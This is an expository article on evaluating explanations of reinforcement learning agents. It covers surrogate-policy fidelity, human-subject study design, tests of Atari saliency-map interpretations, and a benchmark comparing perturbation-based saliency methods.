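# Evaluating interpretability methods for reinforcement learning agents with fidelity measures and human judgement

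## What it means for an explanation of an agent to be faithful and useful

Explainable reinforcement learning is research into making the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and adjusts itself to collect more. The trained program is called an agent. In most current work, the agent's decisions are made by a neural network with far too many parameters for anyone to read, so researchers have developed many methods for explaining agents. Some methods draw heat maps over the screen of a video game, and others produce short video summaries, sentences in English, or a small decision tree that imitates the agent. How to tell whether any of these explanations is good is a separate and less settled problem.

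Fidelity, which some authors call faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what determines the agent's behaviour. An explanation can be faithful and still not help the reader understand the agent. Testing whether it helps requires human judgement, meaning the scored answers, ratings or comments of people who have read the explanation.

An explanation can easily be faithful without being useful, or seem useful without being faithful. A printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful, but nobody would learn anything from it. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) worry about the reverse case in systems that learn to comment on an agent's moves from examples of human commentary. Such a system can produce rationalisations that sound plausible but are not based on how the agent decides, and people may then trust the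 agent more for no good reason.

### What an agent is, and why "why" is hard

LunarLander, a small simulation that researchers often use as a test bed, has all the basic parts. At each moment the environment is in some state, here a list of eight numbers: the lander's horizontal and vertical position, its two velocities, its angle, how fast it is turning, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. The agent picks one of four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy, written π, so that π(s) is the action the agent takes in state s. (Some policies give probabilities over actions instead of a single choice.)

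Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent keeps following its policy. The action-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A lander that is upright and sinking gently towards the pad has a high value before it lands, because value measures expected future rewards.

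An agent's decisions form a sequence in which each action helps determine the next state, whereas an image classifier labels each photograph separately. The reward that explains an agent's action may arrive hundreds of steps later, so a faithful explanation of why it fired its left engine may refer to something that has not happened yet.

An agent also has no ground-truth "correct" action in each state to compare with, as Bewley (2020) points out in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*; its performance is defined only in terms of return and value. Nor is there a label for the correct reason for an action. Most classifiers lack such labels too, but a person can at least check whether a heat map highlights the dog in a picture of one. With an agent, the reader often does not know which object should matter.

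Few existing methods explain an agent's sequences of interactions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorted the literature by what each method explains and counted 176 works on the policy as a whole, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of interactions. Saulières suspects that this imbalance reflects the influence of research on classifiers, where the only things to explain are a single prediction and the whole model.

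### Measuring fidelity by matching actions

The simplest fidelity measure applies to surrogate policies. A surrogate policy is a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, that researchers train to imitate the agent and then read in its place. Write π for the agent's policy, π′ for the surrogate and S for a set of test states. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, a method for turning game-playing agents into trees and equations, use this formula:

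F = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[π′(s) = π(s)], summed over all states s in S

The term 1[…] is 1 when the surrogate and the agent choose the same action and 0 when they differ, so F is the share of test states in which their actions match.

Fidelity weights every state equally, but the person reading an explanation usually cares about only a few. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 states from a lander's flights, and a decision tree matches the agent in 970 of them, for a fidelity of 97%. Suppose also that the 30 mismatches are the states just before a crash, where the agent fires the wrong engine and the tree fires the right one. Studying the tree would not reveal why the lander crashes, because the tree doesn't make the agent's mistake. A second tree that matched the agent in 900 states, with all 100 mismatches during harmless high-altitude drifting, would have a fidelity of 90% but would explain the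 crashes better.

How often a surrogate model agrees with an agent can be a poor guide to how well it performs in the agent's place. Bewley describes decision trees trained to imitate car-driving policies. The largest trees had over 99.9% accuracy on unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In LunarLander, Qian and colleagues distilled one agent into two surrogates. A decision tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states, and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the state's features for each action) in 73.0%. When the surrogates controlled the lander, the tree earned 45.6% of the agent's return and the logistic regression 198.4%.

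Whether the logistic regression was the better of the two surrogates depends on what it is for. Bewley, building on a 2004 argument by Zhou about rule extraction, separates two aims that researchers tend to conflate. If the aim is to replace the agent with something readable, return is what counts and fidelity hardly matters. If the aim is to understand the agent, a surrogate that outperforms it is a problem, since it may lack the flaws the researcher is looking for. Qian and colleagues treat return as the primary measure and fidelity as a secondary diagnostic, which suits the first aim but is the wrong priority for the second. Neither surrogate looks like a good description of the agent, since one performs far worse than the agent and the other far better.

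The choice of states S matters as much as the formula. Bewley distinguishes states that the agent visits, states that the surrogate visits when it is in control, and states that someone has picked out as interesting, and these give different scores. A surrogate's small mistakes carry it into states the agent never visited, where it had no behaviour to imitate, and the two drift further apart with each step. This plausibly explains why a surrogate that rarely disagrees with the agent can still crash.

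A high agreement score can also be uninformative. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in the *ReShap* experiments took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf matched it perfectly. Even a figure of 97% therefore needs to be compared with the score of a trivial surrogate.

A tree can match 100% of an agent's actions without matching its reasons. For example, an agent might fire its main engine whenever it is falling fast, while the tree fires whenever altitude is low. If landers in the test set are falling fast exactly when they are low, the two always agree, but the tree is still wrong about why the agent fires. Only states in which the lander is low but slow, or high but falling fast, would reveal the error. Many explanations, such as heat maps, don't choose actions, so their agreement with the agent can't be measured this way. Researchers instead alter the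 parts of the input that a heat map marks and measure how much the agent's behaviour changes.

### Who judges, and what form the evidence takes

Evaluations of explanations differ in who does the judging, a person or a computation, and in whether the evidence is numerical or descriptive. People often merge these two distinctions. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), for example, classifies user studies as "qualitative" evaluation and fidelity as "quantitative". But a user study in which 50 people each answer four questions yields 200 right-or-wrong answers, which are as quantitative as any fidelity score. A researcher who looks at a heat map and writes that the agent "is watching the ball" has made a qualitative judgement without a user study. Computations can also produce descriptive evidence, such as critiques written by language models.

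*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides assessment into "subjective" and "objective", and counts everything that involves human feedback as subjective. The subjective category therefore includes a person's rate of correct predictions, their stated confidence, and what the survey calls descriptiveness, where authors try to persuade the reader by walking through a case. The survey calls descriptiveness informal and notes that many papers rely on it.

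Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, draw a useful distinction between two kinds of human evidence. Self-report measures are people's ratings of their own understanding, confidence, trust or satisfaction, while task measures score what people can do with the explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, show why the distinction matters. They argue from work with a chess-teaching assistant that ratings can rise even when explanations are poor or incorrect.

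In the most common task measure, people predict the agent's next action from a state and an explanation. This is easy to set up, but Gyevnar and Towers note that people can sometimes guess the answer, and that an agent may take thousands of actions on the way to a goal, so predicting one of them may reveal little about the larger plan. Goal prediction tests whether people understand the agent's overall aim. Researchers train several agents on different reward functions, show people one of the agents with an explanation, and ask them to choose its goal from a list. In other tasks, people identify which change to the state would make the agent act differently, or researchers measure how well a person and an agent work together.

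Each of these tests is fair only for some explanations. A next-action test cannot be used for an explanation that includes the agent's next action, because the explanation gives away the answer. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that sees no explanation, to measure how well people do by guessing.

Self-report is still useful alongside questions that test understanding, because the two together can reveal people who are confident but wrong. These people may be worse off than those who saw no explanation.

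The human study in *ReShap* combined both kinds. Fifty participants saw Ms. Pac-Man states together with a decision tree, worked out which action would follow, and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The study scored their answers against the tree's action rather than the agent's, so the task measures whether people can read the tree. Whether they could predict the agent also depends on the tree's fidelity, so a good score on either measure alone is weak evidence that they could. In a hypothetical case where readers follow the tree correctly 90% of the time and the tree matches the agent 80% of the time, they will predict the agent about 72% of the time, assuming the two kinds of error are independent and rarely cancel out.

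### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the best-known scheme for arranging these options, with three levels in descending order of cost and closeness to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on a real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers test whether doctors make fewer diagnostic errors when they use it. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that an important baseline is how much an explanation written by another human helps. For an agent, the equivalent might be engineers using explanations to look for a fault in a landing controller before deployment.

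Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the output to change. In another task, called forward simulation, they are given an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. Next-action prediction is forward simulation applied to an agent.

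Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers use a formal property, such as the size of a tree, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, and optimise or compare explanations on that property. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property tracks understanding, but they also allow it when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical. Their scheme focuses on interpretability and gives less attention to fidelity. An action-agreement score belongs at this level by default because it needs no participants, but it is a proxy for correctness rather than readability, and a tree can do well on one and badly on the other.

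Much of the case for trees and short programs rests on simulatability. Under the strict definition in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton notes that simulatability may have two senses, one concerning the total size of the model and the other concerning the computation for a single prediction.

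A reader can work out what a decision tree will do in one state without understanding how it behaves in general. A full binary tree ten levels deep has 1,023 yes-or-no tests and 1,024 leaves, too many to hold in mind, yet each decision takes only ten comparisons. With enough depth, even a single decision becomes hard to follow, and Lipton argues that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than a compact neural network. His paper does not cover reinforcement learning, where the problem is if anything worse, because an episode can require hundreds of decisions, each made in a state that the previous one helped to bring about.

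Researchers who evaluate agents tend to judge an explanation by how well a reader can predict behaviour from it. This can be measured, but there is no agreed procedure. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured how often people correctly answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, whereas earlier work measured how far people's numerical estimates were from the true output. Scores from the two methods are not comparable.

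### Why researchers skip user studies

Most papers on explaining agents include no user study; Saulières found one in 55 of 238. *BXRL* (2026), a proposal for explaining patterns in an agent's behaviour, repeats a finding from a 2024 follow-up survey by Milani and colleagues that researchers least often evaluate comprehensibility and preferability, the two properties that most obviously need a human reader.

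In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database for papers across the whole of explainable AI. They found 18,254 and confirmed a human evaluation in 128 of them, or 0.7%. This is probably a serious undercount. The search looked in titles and abstracts for words like "user" or "human" next to words like "evaluation", "test" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five had evaluated with users. A fifth to a quarter seems a better estimate, which is still low for a field meant to help people understand AI.

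The reasons are mostly practical. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the time and money that experiments take, the ethics board approval they require, and the cost of paying highly trained experts. Recruitment is hard even with money. Suh and colleagues observe that specialists who are not already working on the tool are difficult to assemble, and they found papers that used only two or three. Others used college students in place of pilots or doctors.

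Some researchers skip the study because their method is explainable by design or outputs plain English, so they think it is obviously clear. This is the weakest of the reasons, given how often people misread short texts in their own language.

Evaluations with human participants can also be weak. Suh and colleagues found some that asked people to answer yes or no on whether they found a method explainable, and others that compared the method with a rival explanation containing grammatical errors or flawed logic. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

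Without a user study, an evaluation does not directly show whether people understand an explanation. Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, and inspecting the transmitter cannot confirm that a signal has arrived. Tests without people can substitute for a study only if earlier experiments have linked their proxy measures to what readers understand, and few such experiments exist for agents. Developers cannot vouch for their own method either, because domain experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanations they helped to design.

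## Testing what researchers read into Atari saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map over an agent's input that marks the parts said to have influenced its decision. When the agent plays an Atari video game, the input is the screen, so the map highlights objects such as a ball, a paddle or an enemy. These maps easily prompt theories about what the agent is doing, and researchers published dozens of such theories in the late 2010s before anyone tested them systematically.

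### Making a map by blurring the screen

Early saliency maps for agents used gradients, which measure how strongly the network's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. These maps were often hard to interpret. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) instead altered a small patch of the screen (a perturbation) and measured how much the agent's output changed. They blurred the patch because covering it with a grey square would have added edges and a colour that don't belong in the game. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads its pixels over the surrounding area, so the agent has less precise information about where the ball is.

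Each of their agents was a single network with two kinds of output. The actor gives every available action a score, which the network then converts into a probability, and the critic estimates the value of the current state. Write I for the screen images up to the present moment, and I′ for the same images with the latest one blurred around position (i, j). If u(I) is the list of action scores, the importance of that position to the actor is:

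S(i, j) = ½ × ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

The importance of a location is half the sum of the squared changes in the actions' scores when that location is blurred. Suppose an agent has three actions with scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. If blurring the ball changes these to 1.0, 1.5 and −1.0, the ball's importance is ½ × (1 + 1 + 0) = 1. If blurring a corner of the screen only lowers the first score to 1.9, the corner's importance is 0.005 and it stays dark on the map. Greydanus and colleagues sampled positions five pixels apart, calculated importance for the critic's estimate in the same way, and laid both maps over the game video, with the actor in blue and the critic in red.

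Greydanus and colleagues then watched the videos and wrote down what the agents seemed to be doing. In Pong, as the agent set up a winning shot, its map highlighted little except its own paddle. They inferred that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. The Space Invaders agent appeared to pick out single aliens and track them. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it. The critic's map highlighted the far left of the wall for 70 frames, which they described as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

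Nobody knew the right answer in these cases, so the researchers also built one where they did. They added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen, which encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained new agents to copy the expert. These agents could succeed by reading the hints and ignoring the game. Control agents had the same training, but with random hint pixels. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. This is decent evidence of fidelity, because the training determined which agents could benefit from using the hints.

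In the human test, 31 students at Oregon State University watched two of the same agents, one hint-reader and one control, play Breakout, first in plain videos and then in the same videos with saliency maps. When asked which agent had the more robust strategy, 11 students (35.5%) picked the control agent after the plain videos and 18 (58.1%) did after seeing the maps. The number who picked the hint-reader fell from 15 to 8. Students also said what they thought each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the hint-reader, 21 students (67.7%) named the ball after the plain videos, and 21 named the hint pixels after seeing the maps.

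Both questions had right answers, so the results measure task performance rather than self-report. But everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice, so some of the gain may come from a second look. Thirteen of the 31 still failed to pick the control agent. The task was also unusually easy, because a bright patch over dots that have no role in Breakout is a conspicuous sign of a problem, and a viewer doesn't need to work out how the agent uses the dots. The test supports using maps to notice that an agent relies on an odd cue, but it doesn't support readings like "tunneling mode", which infer what the agent has learned from where a map is bright.

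### Forty-six claims and three experiments

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) counted how often researchers made that inference and how often they checked it. They looked at 90 papers that cited the original work on gradient, perturbation, object or attention maps. Object maps mask a whole object instead of a patch, and attention maps come from a component built into the agent's network. Eleven of the 90 papers used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and these contained 46 claims in total.

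In all 46 claims, researchers took a bright region to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims (7%) came with further experimental evidence. Two were from Annasamy and Sycara (2019), who suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes. They placed an extra pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training, and it kept to the route without eating the pellet. They also turned the alien formation in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from its usual spot and failed to clear the aliens. The third was from Rupprecht and colleagues (2018), who suspected that an agent steering a submarine in Seaquest had not learned to surface when oxygen ran low. They ran the agent several more times, and it mostly died of suffocation.

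The 7% figure depends a good deal on one paper. Yang and colleagues (2018) made 17 of the 46 claims in the full list and tested none of them. Two of the eleven papers included an experiment, a proportion that is higher but still poor. Greydanus and colleagues' readings of Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout account for eight of the claims, all untested.

Some of the claims were too vague to test. Yang and colleagues wrote that an agent playing the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance" near its goal. Another claim was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could count against this. They suspect that people interpret the maps using their own categories, such as balls, tunnels and aiming, and assume that the agent has them too.

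### Turning a reading into a claim that can fail

To make such readings testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each one in a fixed form:

{concept} is salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

People commonly interpret salient bricks in Breakout as evidence that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. This claim can be tested by moving the tunnel. An agent that recognises tunnels should respond to one anywhere in the wall, so the pattern of saliency around the tunnel should stay much the same.

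Testing this requires an intervention, a deliberate change made to test a causal claim, and Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they alter:

- A *distortion* changes the pixels but not the state of the game. Blurring a patch is a distortion. It can produce a screen that the game itself would never display, and the network's reaction to such a screen may reveal little about normal play.
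- A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the game state, and the pixels with it, but keeps the concept under test. In a mirror image of a Breakout screen, the tunnel, ball and paddle still stand in the same relation to one another.
- A *fat-hand* intervention changes the concept as well. If an experimenter teleports the player to a new position, several relevant things change at once, and it becomes hard to say which of them mattered.

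Atrey and colleagues argue that semantics-preserving interventions are a better test of the claims people base on saliency maps, because those claims are about concepts while most of the maps come from distortions. They ran their interventions in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game state directly. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a set of passages while avoiding enemies. After watching episodes with saliency maps, they picked three interpretations of the maps that seemed interesting or popular. They tested each with gradient, perturbation and object maps, and measured an object's saliency as the average inside a box around it.

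### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

To test the interpretation that the Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels, they slid the whole pattern of bricks sideways, which moves the tunnel without destroying it. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the agent might have been responding to how close the tunnel was to the paddle. They therefore moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well, but the original saliency pattern still did not return. The tunnel's saliency in the first frame therefore depended on its position on the screen. This result is consistent with an agent that had learned to aim at tunnels on one side only, but not with one that had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

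In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. One reading is that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route, which is possible because the game is deterministic. To test this, Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, setting it to a random number at similar intervals, freezing it for the whole game, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They ran 50 samples of up to 1,000 steps. The agent's reward changed by differing amounts, typically because the agent died early, but the score's saliency stayed close to its usual pattern over time.

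If saliency tracked how the agent used the score, larger disruptions to its play should have come with larger changes in saliency. With object maps, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so even at the highest, one accounts for under 8% of the variation in the other. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix shows that three of the four are significant. The conclusion still holds, because a correlation can be reliably above zero but too small to show that saliency tracks the agent's use of the score. Gradient maps gave correlations of up to 0.286, and perturbation maps gave slightly negative ones.

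The remaining interpretation, which came from watching the videos, was that Amidar's enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, Atrey and colleagues found little relation between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player. They describe this as no correlation, which slightly overstates the result. One of the five enemies tended to be more salient when closer (a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency), and another showed a weaker trend in the opposite direction. More convincing evidence came from an experiment in which they moved salient enemies nearer to or further from the player. The correlations shrank to between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was distinguishable from zero.

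### Right about the pixels, wrong about the reason

None of these results shows that the maps misreport how sensitive the agent is to its pixels. A perturbation map measures how much the agent's output changed when a patch was blurred, although later work found a flaw in the formula that combines these changes. In the Amidar test, the map was bright over the score, and changing the score did disrupt the agent's play, so those pixels mattered, as the map suggested. The map could not show how the agent used them, because the same bright patch was compatible with several different effects on its behaviour.

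Two of the three hypotheses include a claim about behaviour, that the agent aims at the tunnel or dodges the enemy, but the corresponding tests measured only saliency. Atrey and colleagues did not report whether the Breakout agent sent the ball towards the tunnel once the tunnel had moved, or whether the Amidar agent moved away from an enemy placed next to it. An agent could avoid enemies very well without its saliency map growing brighter as they approach. These two tests therefore undermine the map as evidence for the behaviour, but do not show whether the behaviour exists.

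Later work on Pong closes that gap by measuring play directly. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, a previously unknown flaw. This works in normal play because the opponent's paddle also follows the ball. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, altered the game so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The average score of agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21. Human players, who were much worse than the agents at the normal game, scored about the same in both versions.

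Saliency maps of these agents highlight both paddles and the ball, as a viewer would expect of an agent that understands Pong. The maps correctly show that the opponent's paddle matters, but the viewer infers the wrong reason. The finding is consistent with the suspicion of Greydanus and colleagues that their own Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent, though it concerns different agents and a different shortcut. Atrey and colleagues accept that guesses based on saliency maps can be good, and recommend using the maps for exploration, to generate hypotheses that still need to be tested by experiment.

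### How much of the testing is manual

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) object in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that Atrey and colleagues use "manual inspection of the saliency maps" both to form their hypotheses and to check them. If so, the method would have the same weakness it was meant to expose.

The objection is right about forming hypotheses. Atrey and colleagues chose theirs by watching episodes and noting what stood out. People also had to decide which objects to draw boxes around and which changes to the game preserve a concept. The objection is much less fair about testing the hypotheses, because the score and enemy tests use correlations and regressions over average saliency, which can be calculated without looking at a map. The tunnel test comes closer to Huber's description, since it depends on whether saliency patterns look similar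 before and after a shift, with no stated threshold for similarity.

The labour is a more serious problem than the subjectivity. Each hypothesis needs its own intervention and a game rebuilt to allow it, and the whole exercise covered three interpretations in two games. That is too little to rank saliency methods against each other. Huber and colleagues wanted to rank them, so they preferred metrics that a computer can run on thousands of screens. These metrics measure whether the bright pixels affect the agent's output, but they cannot establish whether a claim like "the agent aims at tunnels" is true, and people take such claims away from the maps. Testing a claim requires stating it and working out what would refute it. By 2026, researchers had begun to automate parts of that work with language models.

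Huber and colleagues also warn that user studies alone might only measure how convincing saliency maps look. The Oregon State test largely avoids this problem because the hint pixels gave its questions a right answer. If the students had instead judged the "tunneling mode" reading, their agreement would have shown only that they found it plausible.

### Saliency maps in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still read saliency maps in the way that Atrey and colleagues criticised. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025), they usually make maps for a few frames of one trained agent and interpret its strategy by looking at them, and they seldom follow up with an experiment.

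Examples from 2026 are easy to find, several of them in robotics. *LaST-R1* (2026), which fine-tunes a robot controller with reinforcement learning, presents maps from four task runs in which the bright area moves from the object to its destination. It takes this as confirmation that the method "successfully aligns internal visual cognition with precise physical execution". The maps are compatible with that claim, but they would look much the same if the controller were following its own gripper. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly interprets a map's shift from a nut to a peg over one episode as the network focusing on what matters for the task.

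*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) is more careful, as it measures saliency over whole episodes. It found that some game-playing agents improve when they receive sharper images, and used gradient maps to find out why. In Starpilot, a shooting game, the share of pixels with little influence on the better agent's actions rose from about 0.72 at the standard resolution to 0.82 at the highest. The study interprets the remaining bright pixels as the agent concentrating on enemies and projectiles, and infers that better localisation is a key mechanism behind the improvement. The share of bright pixels cannot show which objects they belong to, or whether the agent uses them to dodge. Removing or displacing a projectile would have tested that, but the study includes no such intervention.

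Other recent work does test its saliency maps, but not always the interpretation drawn from them. *GRAF-VLA* (2026), a method for making saliency maps of robot controllers, checks its maps by masking the regions they rank highest to see whether the controller's behaviour breaks down, and by revealing only those regions to see whether the behaviour is preserved. The paper also reports that some maps highlight corners of the image unrelated to the task. These checks establish that the marked regions matter to the controller, but they don't test the further claim that its attention follows the stages of the task.

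Beylier and colleagues come closest to what Atrey and colleagues asked for. They add up saliency by object over a fixed set of labelled screens, follow the totals through training, and then test whether the objects with high totals affect behaviour. In Breakout, agents trained with two related algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, against about 20% for agents trained with A2C or PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents were almost unaffected. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The saliency totals correctly predicted which agents would fail, but this supports only the modest claim that an agent depends on how the bricks look. The experiment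 does not help answer the older question of whether any of these agents aims at tunnels.

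## Scoring five saliency methods without human participants

Huber and colleagues built their benchmark to compare saliency methods without altering games or recruiting participants. They trained agents on the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Each agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that receives the last four frames as 84 × 84 greyscale images and outputs an action-value for every available action. The trained agent takes the action with the highest value. DQNs play Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two games badly, so the benchmark includes both strong and weak agents.

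Huber and colleagues used five methods to make saliency maps for 1,000 states of each game. They checked whether the maps depended on what the network had learned, and whether the pixels they marked as important had a large effect on its output.

### How the five methods calculate importance

All five are perturbation methods. As before, I is the original screen, I′ is the disturbed screen, and a is the action to explain, usually the one the agent chose.

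Occlusion Sensitivity slides a small square of one colour across the screen and records how far the value of the chosen action falls:

S = Q(I, a) − Q(I′, a)

Noise Sensitivity is the benchmark's name for the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, here with action-values in place of action scores and a sum over every action b:

S = ½ × Σ (Q(I, b) − Q(I′, b))²

SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, comes from Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*. They objected that earlier maps mark things that have nothing to do with the chosen action. In one of their chess positions, the white queen plays no part in the winning move, but removing her changes the value of every move, so earlier methods highlight her. SARFA first converts the action-values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much the chosen action's share falls:

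P(I, a) = exp Q(I, a) / Σ exp Q(I, b)

Δp = P(I, a) − P(I′, a)

It then measures how much the disturbance reshuffles the other actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the other actions' shares after and before the disturbance. The importance is the harmonic mean of Δp and a similarity score K:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

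S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

An invented example shows how much these formulas can differ. An agent in a maze values going up at 3, left at 2 and right at 1, so it goes up. The table gives the importance of three objects when a researcher covers them one at a time.

| Covered object | New values of up, left, right | Occlusion | Noise | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 2, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
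| Fruit above the player | 2, 2, 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Ghost on the right | 3, 2, 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.36 |

Covering the score display lowers the agent's estimate of how good the situation is without changing which action is best. Noise Sensitivity gives the display three times as much importance as the fruit, while SARFA gives it none. The ghost is harder to judge because it doesn't affect the value of going up but is a good reason not to go right. People could reasonably disagree about whether it belongs in the explanation. Puri and colleagues wanted such objects to count for little, but the penalty here is mild because K only falls to 0.68 and a harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller number, Δp.

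The other two methods disturb many regions at once. RISE hides random parts of the screen hundreds or thousands of times and gives a pixel high importance if the chosen action tends to have a high value when that pixel is visible. LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the agent's output based on which patches remain. Huber and colleagues ran LIME with three algorithms for dividing the screen.

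### Randomising the network layer by layer

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) devised the sanity check for saliency maps of image classifiers. A researcher replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and makes a new map of the same screen. The researcher then randomises the next layer as well, and continues until no trained weights are left. Each step destroys some of what the network learned, so a faithful map should change considerably. A map that stays the same does not depend on the trained weights.

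Huber and colleagues compared the before and after maps using three similarity measures, based on pixel ranking, local image structure and edges. Pairs of random maps scored below 0.04 on all three, so a high score indicates a real resemblance.

Most of the methods passed. LIME's maps kept similar edges throughout, but this is probably harmless, because LIME divides a given screen into the same patches regardless of the network's weights. Noise Sensitivity had a more serious problem, because its maps changed little when the output layer was random, even though that layer most directly influences which action the agent takes.

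To find the cause, Huber and colleagues altered the method in two ways. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but switching to Occlusion Sensitivity's formula, which uses only the chosen action, made the maps depend far more on the network's weights. The problem therefore comes from adding up changes over all actions. The output layer converts the network's internal features into action-values. If covering an object changes those features a lot, even random output weights will usually produce large changes in some action-values, so the sum will be large whether or not the layer has learned anything.

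In principle, this also affects the maps in the original work by Greydanus and colleagues. Adding the same amount to every action score does not change their agents' action probabilities, but the formula still gives a positive importance. The benchmark tested only DQNs, so it is unclear how much this distorted their maps.

Passing the check is weak evidence of fidelity, because a method would also pass if it marked one wrong object for a trained network and a different wrong object for a random one. Huber and colleagues therefore use the check to rule out methods that do not work at all, and rank the methods with a different test.

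### Uncovering the most important pixels first

The insertion metric starts with every pixel of the screen hidden. A program uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, starting with those the map ranks most important. After each step, it feeds the partly uncovered screen to the agent and records the output. If the map gives high ranks to the pixels that matter, the output should rise early, and the area under the output curve will be large.

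Suppose an agent's output is 0 on a hidden screen and 1 on the full one, and a program uncovers the screen a quarter at a time, starting with the pixels a saliency map ranks highest. With map A, the output goes from 0 to 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The area under straight lines joining these points is 0.25 × (0.35 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 1.00), or about 0.78. With map B, the output goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and the area is 0.30, which is smaller because map B ranked the useful pixels lower.

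A deletion metric does the reverse, removing the most important pixels first and measuring how fast the output falls. Huber and colleagues left it out because it is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

With a DQN, it is not obvious which output to record. An action-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is within it. In the maze example, covering the score display lowers the value of going up from 3 to 2, but going up remains exactly as much better than the alternatives as before. The benchmark therefore also records an estimate of the action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value of all the actions:

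A(I, a) = Q(I, a) − (1/n) × Σ Q(I, b), where n is the number of actions

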